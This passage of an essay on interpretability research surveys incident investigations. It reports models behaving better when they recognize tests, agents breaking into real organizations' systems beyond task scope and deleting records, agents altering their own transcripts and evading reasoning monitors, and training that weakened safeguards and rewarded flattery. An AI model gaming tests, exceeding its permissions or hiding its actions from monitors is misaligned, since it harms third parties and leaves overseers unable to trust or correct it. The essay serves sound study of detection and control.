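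The repair depended little on this discovery. Training on about 120 examples of secure code made the model behave normally again, and a developer could have tried that without knowing about the feature. The feature was more useful as a warning, because it became more active in some models whose training data was only 5% bad, even when the researchers' usual questions still produced no malicious answers. This was also an easy case for the method, because the researchers knew exactly which training had caused the fault and could compare the model before and after it.

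### A test result that looked too good

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This result was suspect because the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

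Jack Lindsey's team wanted to see how the model would behave if it didn't treat the tests as tests. Neel Nanda described their method in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). They recorded the model's activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and for one like "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a vector v, which they subtracted from the activations h while they ran the tests again:

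v = h(test) − h(real)

h′ = h − α · v

Here α sets the strength of the push. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

Looking inside the model changed what Anthropic knew before the release, but it fixed the test rather than the model. The 8% is only a rough estimate, because the subtraction removed just part of the problem and, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, steering can have side effects.

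Nanda pointed out that nobody could have studied this properly a year earlier, because models weren't yet good enough at spotting tests. Some faults don't exist until a model is capable enough to have them, which is a problem for the hope that understanding can come before performance. Nanda also said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here and that a very crude subtraction had worked.

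Anthropic kept looking for the same suspicion in later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined. The work therefore continued after the fault that had prompted it was gone.

### Predicting what a model will learn

In June 2026, researchers at Goodfire tried to find unwanted behaviours in training data before a model learned them. They described their method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) and, more briefly, in *Predictive Data Debugging*. They studied preference data, which developers use late in training to shape a model's manner and safeguards. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Most of the experiments used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 such examples from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data.

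In theory, training on a reward r changes the model's original probability π₀ of giving response y to prompt x as follows:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here β limits how far training can move the model. Because the reward is a single number, it combines everything the preferred responses have in common, including features nobody meant to reward. Suppose a plain answer and one full of emojis start out equally likely, with rewards of 2 and 3. If β is 1, training makes the emoji answer e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, times as likely as the plain one, even if raters preferred the emoji answer only because it was more helpful.

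To find out what the data rewarded, Bhalla and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They ran both responses from each example through the model before preference training, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the active features.
2. They grouped features that tend to be active together, so that a behavior such as refusing a request didn't end up scattered over many narrow features.
3. They sorted the examples into clusters by the concepts that appeared in either response, ignoring which response was the preferred one.
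4. For each cluster and concept, they measured how much more often the concept appeared in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same measure for the rest of the data.
5. They kept the results that pointed the same way in two separate halves of the data. A language model then described the groups of examples, and the researchers read samples to check the descriptions.

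For instance, in a cluster of 100 examples, a refusal might appear only in the preferred response 10 times and only in the rejected response 50 times. The score would be (10 − 50)/100, or −0.4. If the score in the rest of the data is 0.05, the difference is −0.45, and the researchers would predict that training makes the model refuse less often on requests like those in the cluster. Subtracting the score for the rest of the data matters because preferred responses tend to be longer, so many features appear in them more often for that reason alone.

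Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured which features had become more or less common in its responses. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for effects on particular kinds of prompts, was less accurate (R² = 0.58), probably because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The 90% figure is based on prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't measure how well the method would predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar requests.

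The most important prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, and it did. In some of the training examples, a user presented a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. After training, the model was more likely to help a user who claimed to be a novelist describe how to make a pistol fully automatic.

Developers would test safety anyway, but the method also found things that few people would think to test. One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, and the trained model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. Another cluster taught the model to praise users' nonsensical ideas about physics. An average score would have hidden this, because Goodfire's tests showed roughly no overall change in flattery.

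The researchers tried four kinds of repair:

- **Filtering the data.** They removed the examples, or just the words, that carried the unwanted concept.
- **Changing the reward.** They used r′ = r − λ · s, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the emoji answer has an s of 2, the plain one has an s of 0 and λ is 1, the emoji answer's reward drops from 3 to 1, and the plain answer becomes the more likely one.
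- **Steering during training.** They pushed the activations towards the unwanted concept while the model trained. The model then had no need to learn the concept, and they removed the push afterwards.
- **Changing the prompt.** They asked for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts, so that the model would connect it with being asked, and then left the request out when the model was in use.

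To test these methods, the researchers planted traits in 5% of the training prompts. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the model then did in about half of its responses to a standard set of tests. All four repairs reduced these mentions. Removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which aren't tied to particular words. The researchers had built their detectors from examples of the planted traits, so this was a better test of the repairs than of the search.

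The results for natural faults were mixed. Repairing the data restored the safeguards while keeping a similar gain in general performance. But none of the repairs fully removed the flattery about physics, even though Goodfire had found the examples responsible for it. The same was true of the model's habit of adding links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of which were invented links.

In a related study of an earlier Ai2 model, Goodfire used a linear probe to flag the examples behind a similar loss of safeguards. Removing these examples reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one, reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. The probe worked better than having a language model judge the examples, and cost a tenth as much. This comparison matters because a developer could look for bad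 examples without a probe, by reading the data or having a language model read it.

In its account, published in September, Ai2 emphasizes that Goodfire could do this only because the preference data, intermediate versions and training recipes were public. An outside company couldn't have traced GPT-4o's flattery in the same way. Both organizations benefit from the result, since Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, a product it sells to people who train models, and Ai2 promotes open data. But other researchers can check the work because the data and models are public.

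Of these investigations, this one comes closest to what the debugging view predicts, because the diagnosis came before the final stage of training and improved the resulting models. But it still required a model that worked well enough to have readable features.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

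In each test, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly called the environment a simulation |
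| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Took the internet for a complete replica, then realized it was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |

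Anthropic first attributed these incidents mostly to operational failures, since Claude appeared to think it was attacking a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

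The best evidence for this came from behavioral experiments. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after editing what it had seen. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the transcript without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

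The investigators also examined activations, which for Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted. This finding agreed with the behavioral evidence but added little to it. The available tools couldn't settle the question people most wanted answered, which was whether the model had in some sense registered that it was attacking real systems.

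Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in training either. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks didn't seem to reward it directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct made it rarer. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

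When Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on August 31, the in-depth analysis was still under way, but the company had already made many of the repairs by tightening its monitoring, test environments and rules for outside partners. Isolating the environments properly would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of what was happening inside the models.

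Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. This result shows why Anthropic might need to examine the model's internals in a future incident.

The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5, this time after testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. A faulty connection can't explain those runs, which is another reason to doubt the original diagnosis.

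### OpenAI's breach and its talks with Goodfire

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apparently nobody examined the model's internals in this case. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by the outside evaluator METR and OpenAI's own 51 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them.

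METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Relying on these transcripts was risky because the agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it.

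Someone at OpenAI may have examined activations even though neither report mentions it. Henry also recognizes that the investigators may have had little to gain from trying, since Google DeepMind's team had written that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long runs by agents. OpenAI said its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the company could have stopped this attack without any interpretability in the strict sense.

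The breaches still seem to have increased OpenAI's interest in interpretability. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand what had happened. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would assess the company's models and safeguards on site.

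The timing alone doesn't establish that the breaches were the company's main reason for considering the acquisition. But in 2019, the researchers Olah asked wanted interpretability to help them improve their models, and it couldn't yet do so. Seven years later, one of the largest developers was considering paying billions of dollars for interpretability while investigating a fault.

### Two laboratories change direction

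Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn towards practical problems in December 2025, before any of these breaches. It made the change partly because it was disappointed with its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with fewer features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the scores improved, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered, and the researchers felt they had learned little in the first six months.

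Researchers learned more when they used the autoencoders for specific tasks. For instance, the results were poor when they tried to remove particular knowledge from a model. Nanda's summary was that autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept interests them.

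The team therefore recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are tests researchers can run today that track something they will need later. One example is stopping a current model from behaving as if it is being tested, since future models will also have to pass valid tests. The team still values curiosity, but Nanda's rule is to explore for about two weeks and then look for an objective task that can show whether the discovery is real and useful.

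The other reason was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognizing when they are being tested, so researchers no longer have to guess which problems more advanced systems will have. A team that waits for capable models before choosing its problems accepts that interpretability comes after performance, at least for the faults it cares about most.

Anthropic had been more committed than almost anyone to fully explaining how models work. In the update it published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that a full explanation of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that turn internal activity into text work well enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring its models. They aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The team now focuses on catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its output and on tracing unwanted behavior to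 its root causes, while continuing some basic research.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern faults. People investigating an incident often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its surroundings drove the decision, and they have to explain the answer to the public. The written reasoning of the newest models is also becoming less informative. Anthropic wants monitors that read activations partly because it expects the alternatives to get worse.

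One researcher questioned these changes in a comment on DeepMind's announcement, doubting that anybody can plan important discoveries by asking how they will be useful within ten years. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. Both may be right, since a field can depend on rare breakthroughs and still make most of its advances in small steps.

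More specifically, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that once interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that never look inside a model, researchers will keep whatever performs best, even if it explains nothing. Its example is translating activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the translator may invent thoughts that the model never had. A monitor could therefore be accurate enough to be useful without helping its users understand the model.

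The Mythos 5 investigation partly supports this objection. Detecting a concept such as "test" in a model's activations is manageable. But to decide whether a model was misrepresenting its own view of the evidence, investigators would need to know how it combines many concepts and what counts as its view. Advocates of ambitious work promise something close to this when they compare a full account of a network to a debugger. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that such work could succeed with more time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. It argues that more researchers should now choose practical problems.

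### Where the investigators' tools came from

These investigations were prompted by faults that appeared only after the models were performing well, but the methods came from earlier research. Anthropic could subtract a single vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations because networks often represent a concept as a direction. Researchers had been exploring that idea since at least 2013, when word2vec's users found that the difference between two word vectors could capture a relation such as past tense. The autoencoders that OpenAI and Goodfire used grew out of sparse coding. Researchers adapted them to language models in 2023 as part of the effort to explain models completely, which Anthropic's team has now scaled back.

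This supports the deliberate-effort view, but some useful methods didn't need a long research program. Restarting transcripts, which revealed the most about Mythos 5, required no knowledge of the model's internals. Steering is simple enough that engineers might have invented it as soon as they needed it. Sparse autoencoders support the view more strongly, because they took years of work that few developers would have started during an emergency.

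Researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind have also begun to choose which interpretability methods to develop partly by looking at what their models have recently done wrong. If the monitors and root-cause tools they are working on succeed, investigators a few years from now will be using methods that did come from debugging.
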